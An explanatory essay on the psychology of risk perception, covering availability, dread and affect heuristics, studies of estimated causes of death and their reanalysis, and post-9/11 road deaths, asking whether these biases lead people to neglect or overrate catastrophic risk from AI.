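# How memorable images and dread shape the ranking of catastrophic risks, and where this leaves AI

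## What are availability, dread and concreteness, and what does it mean to rank risks?

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies how people judge dangers. Their judgments can differ a good deal from how large the dangers are. People judge partly by what they can remember, picture and feel. This works fairly well for everyday hazards such as car accidents, since most people know someone who has had one. People have far fewer memories to draw on when they judge catastrophic risks, those that could kill millions of people or end civilisation, and fewer for some of these risks than for others.

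Most adults can picture the mushroom cloud of a nuclear explosion from photographs of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later weapons tests. Much of the world saw the crowded hospital wards of a pandemic on the news in 2020. People have no such memories of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. They know it from arguments and films. This difference could distort how citizens, experts and governments rank the dangers, in either direction. They might rank AI too low because an AI catastrophe has no past victims, or too high because films have depicted one for decades.

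### Judging a danger by what comes to mind

To judge how common divorce is in their town, people usually think of the couples they know rather than look up the figure. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) used this example in *Availability* to introduce the availability heuristic, a mental short cut in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The short cut is usually sound, because people recall common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. A driver who passes an overturned car will for a while think accidents more likely, though the road is no more dangerous than before. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), also by Tversky and Kahneman, adds that seeing a house burn probably affects people more than reading about the fire in the local paper. Experiments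 that ask people to guess how many die of various causes later became a standard test of the idea.

When people can't recall examples of a danger, they have to imagine them. Imaginability is how easily a person can picture an event, whether or not it has ever happened. *Judgment under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who judges the risk of an expedition by imagining mishaps the party could not cope with. If a companion describes many of them vividly, the trip will look extremely dangerous, even though disasters that are easy to imagine can be very unlikely. If the real dangers are hard to imagine, or nobody thinks of them, the trip will look far safer than it is. The claim that people neglect AI risk and the opposing claim that they overrate it both start from this passage.

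Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to events so unusual that past history seems no guide. They proposed that people judge how likely such an event is by constructing a story that leads to it from the present and considering how plausible the story is. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or nearly so, and one compelling story can make it seem probable. Their example was an accidental nuclear war, which they supposed many readers had found likelier after seeing a film about one. They suspected that people keep such stories simple, changing a few obvious things and assuming everything else stays the same, and that having one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. The experiments in the 1973 paper dealt with things that can be counted, such as words with a given letter in a given place, so the part of the theory that bears most on AI was untested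 conjecture.

Vividness is a property of the information about a danger, so even a danger that has never occurred can be described vividly. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, use a definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in which information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke images, and close to the person in time, space or sensory experience. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is more vivid than a line of print giving the odds of lung cancer, even if the line of print is more informative.

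### Judging a danger by how it feels

People use the affect heuristic when they judge a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it makes them feel. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains that people link the images in their minds with good or bad feelings, and rely on those feelings because doing so is easier than weighing pros and cons. Someone who likes mobile phones will tend to think they are both more useful and safer than someone who dislikes them will, though usefulness and safety are separate matters. These feelings arise quickly, which an abstract on the affect heuristic from the Stanford Center on Longevity illustrates by asking readers to notice how fast they react to the words "treasure" and "hate".

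If people use this shortcut for AI, their feelings about a chatbot that helps with homework may affect how they judge the danger from a future system that might escape human control, because both are called AI. They may judge that remote danger to be smaller if they enjoy the chatbot and larger if they resent it, without having thought about the danger itself.

Dread is a narrower feeling, the fear of an outcome that is terrible in itself. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of being eaten alive by a shark, and places cancer high on the same scale. People also tend to fear a plane crash, which kills many at once in one place, more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time. Researchers who study how people rate risks group together traits whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. They use "dread risk" for the group that includes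 uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, and "unknown risk" for the group that includes new, unobservable and delayed.

Dread can also make an event seem more likely. People dwell on outcomes they badly want or fear, such as a sweepstakes win or an air crash, and Tversky and Kahneman argued that dwelling on an outcome makes it easier to bring to mind and so makes it seem more likely. Even an abstract danger may frighten people. According to Nieman Reports, people are likely to be more afraid of a risk they find hard to understand, and more afraid still if they cannot see it.

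### Four meanings of "concrete"

Someone who complains that a danger is not concrete may mean that it has never happened, that it is hard to picture, that it arouses no feeling, or that it could not affect their own life. A danger can fit some of these descriptions and not others. Heart disease has killed millions and could well kill the speaker, yet few people dread it as they dread sharks. A shark attack is easy to picture and frightens even people who live far from the sea. Nisbett and Ross define vividness by how easily something is pictured, how much feeling it arouses and how close it is to the person, but not by whether it has ever happened.

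The table places four dangers on each meaning. The entries are rough judgements from common knowledge, not measurements.

| Danger | Has it happened? | Is it easy to picture? | Does it arouse feeling? | Could it touch me? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Partly: two cities in 1945, never an exchange between nuclear powers | Yes: the mushroom cloud, the ruins | Strong dread | Yes, but it is remote from daily life |
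| Pandemic | Yes, repeatedly | Yes: wards, masks, empty streets | Strong in an outbreak, weaker afterwards | Yes: most people have lived through one |
| Climate change | Yes: it is under way, gradually | Partly: fires and floods, but not the slow warming | Mixed | Yes, though many people place the harm far off |
| AI catastrophe | No | Yes as a film plot, poorly as an argument | Mixed: unease, and liking for useful tools | Unclear: the tools are familiar, the route to harm is not |

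Nuclear war has less precedent than its imagery suggests. In 1945 the only country with the bomb used it twice. Two nuclear-armed states have never fired such weapons at each other, so anyone who pictures that war is extrapolating from two ruined cities. People have no smaller case of AI catastrophe to extrapolate from, but they have plenty of images of it, and those images may show the wrong thing. Films favour armed robots, whereas people could lose control of software running on ordinary servers, which would leave little to photograph.

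Concreteness is best defined as the degree to which a danger has past cases, a clear image and a known way of doing harm. The last of these matters more than it may seem. Most people know roughly how a bomb kills and how a virus spreads between people. People who warn about AI describe several routes to disaster, but a listener has to follow an argument to understand any of them. The definition should exclude how people feel about a danger and how close it is to them personally, because either can change while the danger's past cases, image and way of doing harm stay the same.

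### Likelihood, worry and priority

People can rank risks by judged likelihood (how probable they think each one is), by worry (how much each one frightens or preoccupies them), or by priority for action (where they think time and money should go next). These rankings can differ. A householder may think a fire unlikely and lose no sleep over it, yet fit a smoke alarm before doing anything else to the house. The same person may be terrified of sharks and reasonably do nothing about them. People who say that the public "ranks AI low" often don't specify which ranking they mean.

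Likelihood and priority differ most where the stakes are highest. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a short essay prompted by public arguments about AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a society ignores any danger whose expected deaths, the probability *p* multiplied by the number killed *N*, fall below some small figure *T*. It may then ignore a danger only if *p* is less than *T*/*N*, so the threshold for a disaster that would kill eight billion people is a million times lower than for one that would kill eight thousand. A person can therefore rank AI catastrophe as the least likely of four dangers and still give it the highest priority without contradiction. Price complains that even well-qualified commentators overlook this.

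The rule is less useful for ranking risks when the possible damage is extreme, because it can then justify spending on almost any of them. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a list that includes asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, AI and hostile aliens. It argues that the chances are low, but the damage would be so great that heavy spending on prevention and survival makes sense. Ranking these risks still requires estimates of how probable each one is and how much difference the money would make.

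Citizens, experts and governments can all form each of these rankings, but outsiders see different ones from each group. Pollsters often ask citizens about worry, or about salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Experts are more likely to be asked for a probability. Governments show their priorities in budgets, laws and official lists of national risks, which may not match what ministers privately think is likely. A mismatch between a poll about worry and a table of expert probabilities therefore doesn't by itself show that either group is mistaken.

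### Two hypotheses about AI

According to the neglect hypothesis, people and governments rank AI catastrophe too low because it is abstract. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a more general argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), where he suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener coined the term "unavailability heuristic" for the neglect of rare catastrophes that nobody can recall. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), he treats this neglect as a cause of both political failure and private misjudgement.

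The neglect hypothesis predicts that people will rank AI catastrophe below dangers that have occurred before, even when informed judges consider those dangers no more probable. The gap would be at least as large in worry as in judged likelihood, because people have no past suffering from an AI catastrophe to recall. Hearing a clear account of how AI could cause such harm would raise people's estimates of its likelihood. A sudden, visible harm from AI would prompt a stronger government response than the new information justified.

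The overrating hypothesis holds that science fiction has made AI catastrophe so easy to picture that people rank it higher than the evidence warrants. Yudkowsky also offers a mechanism for this. Adding a detail to a story never makes it more probable, but people tend to find the detailed version more plausible. A machine revolt that begins in a military laboratory is less likely than one that begins anywhere, yet films present the story with many such details. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who objected that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while underfunding the emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

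If this hypothesis is right, people who have seen many films about hostile machines should give higher estimates of the risk from AI than otherwise similar people who have not. The catastrophes people describe when asked should resemble film plots. A successful new film should raise AI's ranking even though the risk itself has not changed, and we would expect governments to prepare for cinematic dangers at the expense of dull ones. Fiction might also lower AI's ranking, if people dismiss a warning because it reminds them of a film.

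Both hypotheses assume that people think an event is more likely when it comes easily to mind. They differ on whether someone who hears of an AI catastrophe pictures nothing or a scene from a film. Both could be right. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. For example, if seven independent events each have a 10 per cent probability, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Someone could therefore overrate the chance of a robot uprising and still underrate the total chance that AI goes badly wrong.

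Calling a risk's ranking "too low" or "too high" also assumes that there is a correct ranking. Researchers can compare people's guesses about shark attacks with death counts, but they have no such counts for AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about its probability. A ranking alone therefore can't prove that people neglect or overrate the risk. It is easier to find out what changes the ranking. If people change their estimates after seeing a picture that contains no information about the probability, imagery is affecting their judgement, whatever the true probability is.

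## Do people overestimate the dangers they hear most about?

Textbooks often teach that people overestimate the dangers they see in the news, but the claim rests mainly on one 1978 study of causes of death. A 2024 reanalysis confirmed that the news favours dramatic deaths, but found little sign that people's estimates follow the coverage. If the textbook claim is right, years of headlines and films about hostile machines could have raised the public's estimate of AI risk, and a danger that gets little coverage would seem smaller than it is.

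### Is it the ease of recall or the amount?

The best-known test of the availability heuristic used letters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But words that start with K, such as "king" and "kitchen", come to mind more easily than words with K third, such as "cake" and "ask". People who judge how common words are by how easily they can think of examples should therefore choose first place, and 105 of the 152 did so for most of the letters. For every letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third. In other versions, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

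Tversky and Kahneman's choice of letters allows another explanation for the wrong answers. In the word count they used, only eight consonants appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first, and all five of their test letters came from those eight. Someone who had noticed only that most consonants are more common at the start of a word would have given the same wrong answers without searching memory.

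It was also unclear whether the judgment depended on how easily examples came to mind or on how many did, since someone who finds words beginning with K quickly also finds more of them. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) separated the two by asking people to recall either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they were. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are harder to recall. People who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few examples to find. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave people a reason to disregard the difficulty.

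*When Thinking Feels Difficult* (Schwarz, 2005) describes a version about health, in which male students recalled either three or eight habits that raised their risk of heart disease, then rated that risk on a seven-point scale. Among men with no family history of the disease, the average rating was 3.9 after recalling three habits and 3.1 after recalling eight. Among men with a family history, it rose from 4.6 to 5.4. Schwarz's explanation is that people go by how easy recall feels when a question matters little to them or they are in a hurry, and by what they actually remember when it matters and they have time to think. People would usually answer a survey question about a remote catastrophe by how easy recall feels.

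Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined the published and unpublished experiments on ease of recall. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), they found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' tendency to print positive results. But when another team repeated 12 psychology experiments on a large, nationally representative sample, only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. Most of the experiments behind the moderate effect were small. The failed replication used the kind of sample that pollsters use, so it is the better guide to how ease of recall might affect public opinion.

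### Estimating what people die of

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) listed 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which had killed nobody there since 1949, to all diseases combined. They made 106 pairs from the list and asked 111 University of Oregon students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans a year, and how many times more. The researchers regarded the League members as some of the best-informed citizens in town.

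Some of the mistakes were very large. The table shows five pairs, with the students' average answers in the last column. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few enormous answers.

| Commoner cause, then rarer cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly | Students' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, all accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% | Accidents kill 25 times more |
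| Asthma, tornadoes | 21 | 42% | 68% | Tornadoes kill about 3 times more |
| Lightning, botulism (a rare food poisoning) | 52 | 37% | 45% | Botulism kills about 3 times more |
| Asthma, botulism | 920 | 59% | 75% | Asthma kills 1.5 times more |
| Road accidents, diabetes | 1.4 | 99% | 96% | Road accidents kill 356 times more |

These are among the worst results. Across all the pairs, the students chose correctly 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

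Comparing pairs of causes can't show which of the two people have misjudged, so Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another 74 students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. They gave each student one true figure to start from, either 50,000 road deaths or 1,000 electrocutions. Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Students given the road death figure estimated about 380 deaths a year from botulism, which killed 2, and about 2,100 from diabetes, which killed about 39,000. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the primary bias. It may have nothing to do with vivid images, since people who are unsure of a number tend to guess towards the middle.

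The study became famous for the secondary bias, in which students gave very different estimates for causes of death that were about equally common. The researchers drew a curve through the estimates to show what students typically guessed for a cause of a given frequency. Estimates for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were above the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the first group as sensational events and most of the second as "undramatic, quiet killers".

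In the study, a cause counted as overestimated if the guess for it lay above this curve. The students who started from the road deaths guessed about 8,400 homicides a year, less than half the true number of about 18,900. Homicide counted as overestimated only because their guess was twice what the curve predicted for a cause of that frequency. Writers who cite the study as proof that people overestimate the number of murders have misread it.

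To see whether the press might be responsible, the researchers counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them about 15 times the space. The more deaths it reported from a cause, the higher students' estimates for that cause tended to be relative to the curve, with a correlation of almost 0.6.

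Lichtenstein and colleagues raised two other possible explanations for that correlation. Students are young, and they are more likely to have known someone who died on the road than someone who died of a stroke. They also know many living people with asthma, so they think of it as an illness rather than a cause of death.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by warning 30 students that memorable, imaginable and much-publicised causes of death tend to seem more common than they are. They asked the students to allow for this when judging 31 of the pairs, and gave a control group of 22 no warning. The warned students were best at picking the more common cause on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12, and the original participants on 9. The warned students were closest to the true ratio between the two causes on 13 pairs, the unwarned students on 6, and the original participants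 on 12. Since the original participants had done almost as well without a warning, the researchers saw no evidence that it had worked. They then showed students earlier wrong answers to 19 pairs and asked for better ones. An average of 53.8 per cent of the warned students improved on the old answer, against 52.4 per cent of the unwarned. Either people can't undo the influence of publicity by trying, or publicity was not the main cause of their errors.

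### The 2024 reanalysis

Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. Pachur did so in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), using the original data and later repetitions of the study. Pachur also searched 816 articles and found two more datasets with both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage. One was a German dataset with 45 participants, from *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* by Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), and the other came from a Swiss study of 85 people by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012).

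Pachur first sorted the causes by how the original researchers had described them, which gave 22 dramatic causes and 17 undramatic ones. The researchers had described the other two, suicide and deaths connected with pregnancy, as neither. Some of the descriptions came from passages about which causes people had over- or underestimated, so this sorting was likely to favour the original finding. As a check independent of the old results, Pachur asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was on a nine-point scale. Their ratings largely agreed with the sorting.

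Pachur then ranked the causes of death in each country by true deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. He put every ranking on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is a cause's place, counting from the rarest, and *N* is the number of causes. In the American data, tornadoes are the tenth rarest of 41 causes, so their true rank is 9/40, or about 0.23. They came 27th (0.65) in participants' ratings of how often they heard about such deaths in the media, but only 15th (0.35) in the students' estimates. Subtracting the true rank gives a distortion of about 0.43 for coverage and 0.13 for the estimates.

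Pachur then tested whether estimates were distorted upward more for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones of similar frequency. The table gives the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if drama makes a difference than if it makes none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. By convention, anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

| Dataset | Coverage, sorted causes | Coverage, drama ratings | Estimates, sorted causes | Estimates, drama ratings |
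|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three together | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Dramatic causes of death get more coverage than equally common undramatic ones in all three countries, although one of the two German tests was inconclusive. People also give dramatic causes higher estimates in the original American data, but only moderately, and not in the other two datasets. When the three datasets are combined, a dramatic cause ranks about ten places higher in coverage, in a list of 41, than an equally common undramatic one, but only about one place higher in people's estimates.

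The evidence that drama has no effect at all on estimates is weaker. Pachur found eight more datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage. With all 11 combined, the Bayes factors were 0.40 for the sorted causes and 0.67 for the ratings, both inconclusive, and causes with higher drama ratings still had slightly higher estimates. Drama may therefore have a small effect, but it would be far smaller than the slant in the news.

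### Counting acquaintances

If people don't base their estimates on the news, they may base them on deaths among people they know. Hertwig and colleagues asked 40 people to write down how many of their relatives, friends and acquaintances had died of each cause. The researchers used the totals to predict which of two causes another group would say killed more people. For example, if the 40 had recalled 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, the researchers would have predicted that about 75 per cent of the other group would choose heart disease. They made a rival prediction from how often phrases such as "died from breast cancer" appeared in German newspapers.

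Counts of deaths among acquaintances predicted people's choices better than newspaper counts for the original causes of death and for a set of infectious diseases. For types of cancer, newspaper counts also predicted the choices well. In Pachur's analysis of the three datasets, the Bayes factor for a link between estimates and deaths among acquaintances was 120, compared with 0.17 for a link with media coverage. Deaths among acquaintances also tracked true death rates somewhat better than coverage did, so it is sensible to rely on them.

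Tversky and Kahneman could still be right that people judge by the examples that come to mind. Pachur suggests that people are selective about which examples they use, and discount a murder on the news because they know that murders get reported and heart attacks don't. However, Hertwig and colleagues found that a rule involving no recalled examples predicted choices about as well as recalled cases among acquaintances did. Under this rule, people keep a rough running sense of how common things are and shift their guesses towards the average. The evidence against a strong media effect on estimates is therefore better than the evidence for any particular account of how people form them.

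Pachur's method could also miss some distortions. Someone who believes there are 50,000 murders a year when there are 19,000 may still put murder in the right place on the list. The analysis also used group averages, which can hide a minority whose judgments do follow news coverage, though Hertwig and colleagues had reached similar conclusions when they looked at individuals.

### Coverage and worry

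The press still reports deaths much as the *Register-Guard* did in 1975. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles about those causes in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths but 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

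The terrorism figure needs some care because it divides by deaths in the United States, of which there were 16, but the article count also included coverage of terrorism in conflicts (Acisu, 2025, who documented the method). Someone who reads about an attack abroad does not learn anything false about the danger at home. The general pattern is better supported, since a check on more than 200 American news outlets gave similar results.

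Heavy coverage may affect how much people worry even if it barely affects their estimates. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 per cent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely followed it. The survey can't show that the coverage caused the worry, because people who already fear crime or live among it have more reason to read about it. Pachur's analysis did not measure worry and does not rule out that the media influence it.

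### Dangers with no victims to count

Almost every adult knows somebody who has died of heart disease or cancer, but no one has lost a friend to an AI catastrophe or a war between nuclear powers. People who judge those dangers by counting deaths among their acquaintances will get zero and may dismiss the danger, as the neglect hypothesis predicts. If they rely on news and films instead, they have no such deaths to weigh against what they see. The media effect that Pachur did not find for ordinary causes of death could then appear, which would support the overrating hypothesis.

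The closest cases in the 1978 data are causes of death that hardly any participant had come across. Smallpox had killed no American for a quarter of a century, yet the students' average guess was 88 deaths a year in one group and 37 in the other. They did not guess zero, even though they had no victims to recall. But the same students guessed too high for almost every rare cause, including undramatic ones such as whooping cough, so frightening images of smallpox may not be the reason. An error of a few dozen deaths is also weak evidence of how people judge an event that could kill millions.

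The questions also differ in kind. Participants in all these studies estimated how many people die each year from various causes, numbers that an official can look up. To judge the risk of an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war, they would have to estimate the likelihood of a single event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman thought people do this by making up a story of how the event might happen. Psychologists have tested that idea separately by asking people to imagine events, but the studies of causes of death neither confirm nor refute it.

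Many people know someone who died of COVID-19, so they can judge a future pandemic partly by personal experience. That experience could lead them to take pandemics more seriously than nuclear war or AI, even if they had seen equally frightening pictures of all three. But it could also lead them to underestimate a worse pandemic, because most people infected with COVID-19 survived.

Whether films lead people to overestimate the danger of AI depends largely on whether people discount fiction as they seem to discount the news. They have more reason to discount fiction, since a robot uprising in a film never happened. But Pachur suggests that people may be able to discount an example only when they can tell where it came from, and treats this as a question for future research. Someone whose idea of a machine revolt comes from dozens of half-remembered films, trailers and headlines may no longer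 know which parts were fiction.

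## Why are some hazards dreaded more than their death tolls suggest, and is AI one of them?

In the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, ahead of cars, handguns and smoking. They also gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so a mistaken belief that it was killing large numbers of people can't explain their ranking. They must have meant something more by "risky" than how many people a thing kills.

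### Mapping hazards by their traits

Research in the psychometric paradigm asks people to rate many hazards on many traits, then looks for patterns behind the ratings. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) set out the method, using a list of 30 hazards that ranged from nuclear power and pesticides to bicycles and power mowers. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) used the same list to compare lay people with experts.

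Participants first judged how risky each hazard was overall. They gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard they thought 20 times as risky got 200. The researchers also had people rate each hazard on nine traits:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether it kills at once or after a delay
- whether the people exposed to it understand it
- whether scientists understand it
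- whether people can control it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people dread it or can think about it calmly
- whether a mishap is likely to be fatal

The researchers averaged the ratings and looked for traits that rose and fell together across the hazards. For example, people usually thought that the risks they took voluntarily were also well understood and controllable. When traits overlap this much, two scores for each hazard can replace most of the information in nine. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding those scores. It gives each hazard two numbers, *D* and *U*, and each trait two weights, *a* and *b*, chosen so that this formula reproduces the ratings as closely as possible:

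standardised rating ≈ *a* × *D* + *b* × *U*

The traits fall into two groups, those with a large *a* and a small *b* and those with the reverse. The calculation uses only the numbers, and the researchers name the groups afterwards from the traits in each. They then plot every hazard on a map, with *D* on the horizontal axis and *U* on the vertical.

The best-known map of hazards, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), uses 18 traits to place 81 hazards along two axes, dread risk and unknown risk.

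| | Traits at the high end | Hazards near the high end | Hazards near the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread risk | Uncontrollable, dreaded, fatal, catastrophic, unfairly distributed, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary | Nuclear war, reactor accidents, nerve gas accidents | Caffeine, aspirin |
| Unknown risk | Unobservable, new, delayed, unknown to the people exposed, unknown to science | Genetic engineering, microwave ovens, radioactive waste | Handguns, car accidents |

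Nuclear war is extremely high on dread but near the middle on unknown risk, presumably because people felt they knew what a bomb does. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste are high on both. Microwave ovens, which were fairly new in American kitchens, are high on unknown risk and low on dread.

The map depends on which hazards and traits the researchers choose, and some traits have moved between the groups. In the 1978 study, involuntary risks tended to be new and poorly understood, whereas in Slovic's map involuntariness is grouped with dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) retested nine traits and found that catastrophic, dreaded and fatal still grouped together, as did unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But for half of the risks, uncontrollable and involuntary formed a third group. This matters for AI because many warnings about it concern loss of control,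 the trait whose place on the map is least settled.

### Lay people, experts and nuclear power

*Rating the Risks* compared how 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk experts ranked 30 hazards by risk. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power first, while the club members ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. All three lay groups thought X-rays were less risky than the experts did, so they were not simply afraid of radiation.

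The experts' scores followed yearly deaths so closely that Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. The lay groups' scores followed deaths only moderately well. The League members' and students' scores could be predicted almost perfectly when the prediction also included people's ratings of how dreaded and how lethal each hazard was, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

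Asked to suppose that the next year was a disastrous one for nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. Some of the gap may come from respondents counting later cancer deaths, which the official figure left out. Even so, many lay people plainly thought an accident could be worse than the engineers did, and a person who expects 100,000 deaths has a reason to worry that is separate from any feeling of dread.

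In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a later set of ratings by 175 people to see how much of the ratings came from expected deaths. They used average scores for 84 products, technologies and activities, leaving out items such as war and terrorism. They gave each trait a weight for how strongly it predicted the overall risk and dread scores with the other traits held constant, where 0 means no link. People's estimates of yearly deaths had a weight of 0.37 for overall risk but only 0.05 for dread. Danger to future generations had the largest weight for both, 0.77 for overall risk and 0.57 for dread. A hazard's newness made no clear difference to either score.

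Gregory and Mendelsohn's conclusion that expected deaths do not explain dread at all is too strong. When they simplified the ratings to low, middle and high, the weight of expected deaths rose to 0.23 for dread and 0.62 for overall risk. Dread is therefore less closely tied to expected deaths than overall risk is, but it may not be wholly separate from them. People also gave lower dread scores to things they enjoyed, which fits the affect heuristic.

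### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and in October airline passengers travelled 20 per cent fewer miles than a year earlier. Some people probably drove instead, which is much more dangerous. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles, according to *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006).

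Gigerenzer estimated how many people died because of the switch from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks. As a baseline, he took the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had about nine more crashes a month than average. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 deaths aboard the four hijacked planes. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and both driving and crashes returned to normal after about a year.

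Critics have questioned both Gigerenzer's numbers and his explanation. In 2009, Su, Tran and colleagues reanalysed the last three months of 2001 in *Driving under the influence (of stress)* and found no significant national increase in miles driven or in road deaths. American driving had been growing by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1970, so the increase Gigerenzer reported for those months was close to the normal trend. The researchers did find more road deaths in the Northeast, where the attacks had happened, and more drivers cited for alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

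Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state, as described in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). In late 2001 the average monthly increase in driving was 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many highways or cars for their population. Road deaths rose where driving rose, and were not clearly higher closer to New York. This is better evidence than the test by Su and colleagues, which compared only nine monthly totals and could easily have missed a real change.

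In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) also allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's rate for October to December, and up to 2,300 in all. The attacks very probably led to extra road deaths, but the number is uncertain.

It is harder to show that dread caused the extra road deaths after September 11. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to Gigerenzer, warns of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. New airport security also made flying slower, which gave people who were not afraid a reason to drive.

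Evidence from other attacks suggests that how people act on fear depends on their alternatives. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer Underground journeys and 10.6 per cent more cycling than predicted. There were 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of the year, most of them presumably injuries, and no increase in car casualties.

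All these people were reacting to recent attacks that many had watched on television. Their reactions show that a frightening event can change behaviour in ways that lead to deaths, but not whether people would change their behaviour as much over a danger they know only from arguments.

### Is dread an error?

If dread led people to drive when flying was safer, it looks like a mistake that information could correct. On this view, a government that gives most attention to the most dreaded hazards will save fewer lives than one that follows the death figures. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study that seems to support this. People supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its risks and did not know which technology the figures described, so the name alone apparently reduced support.

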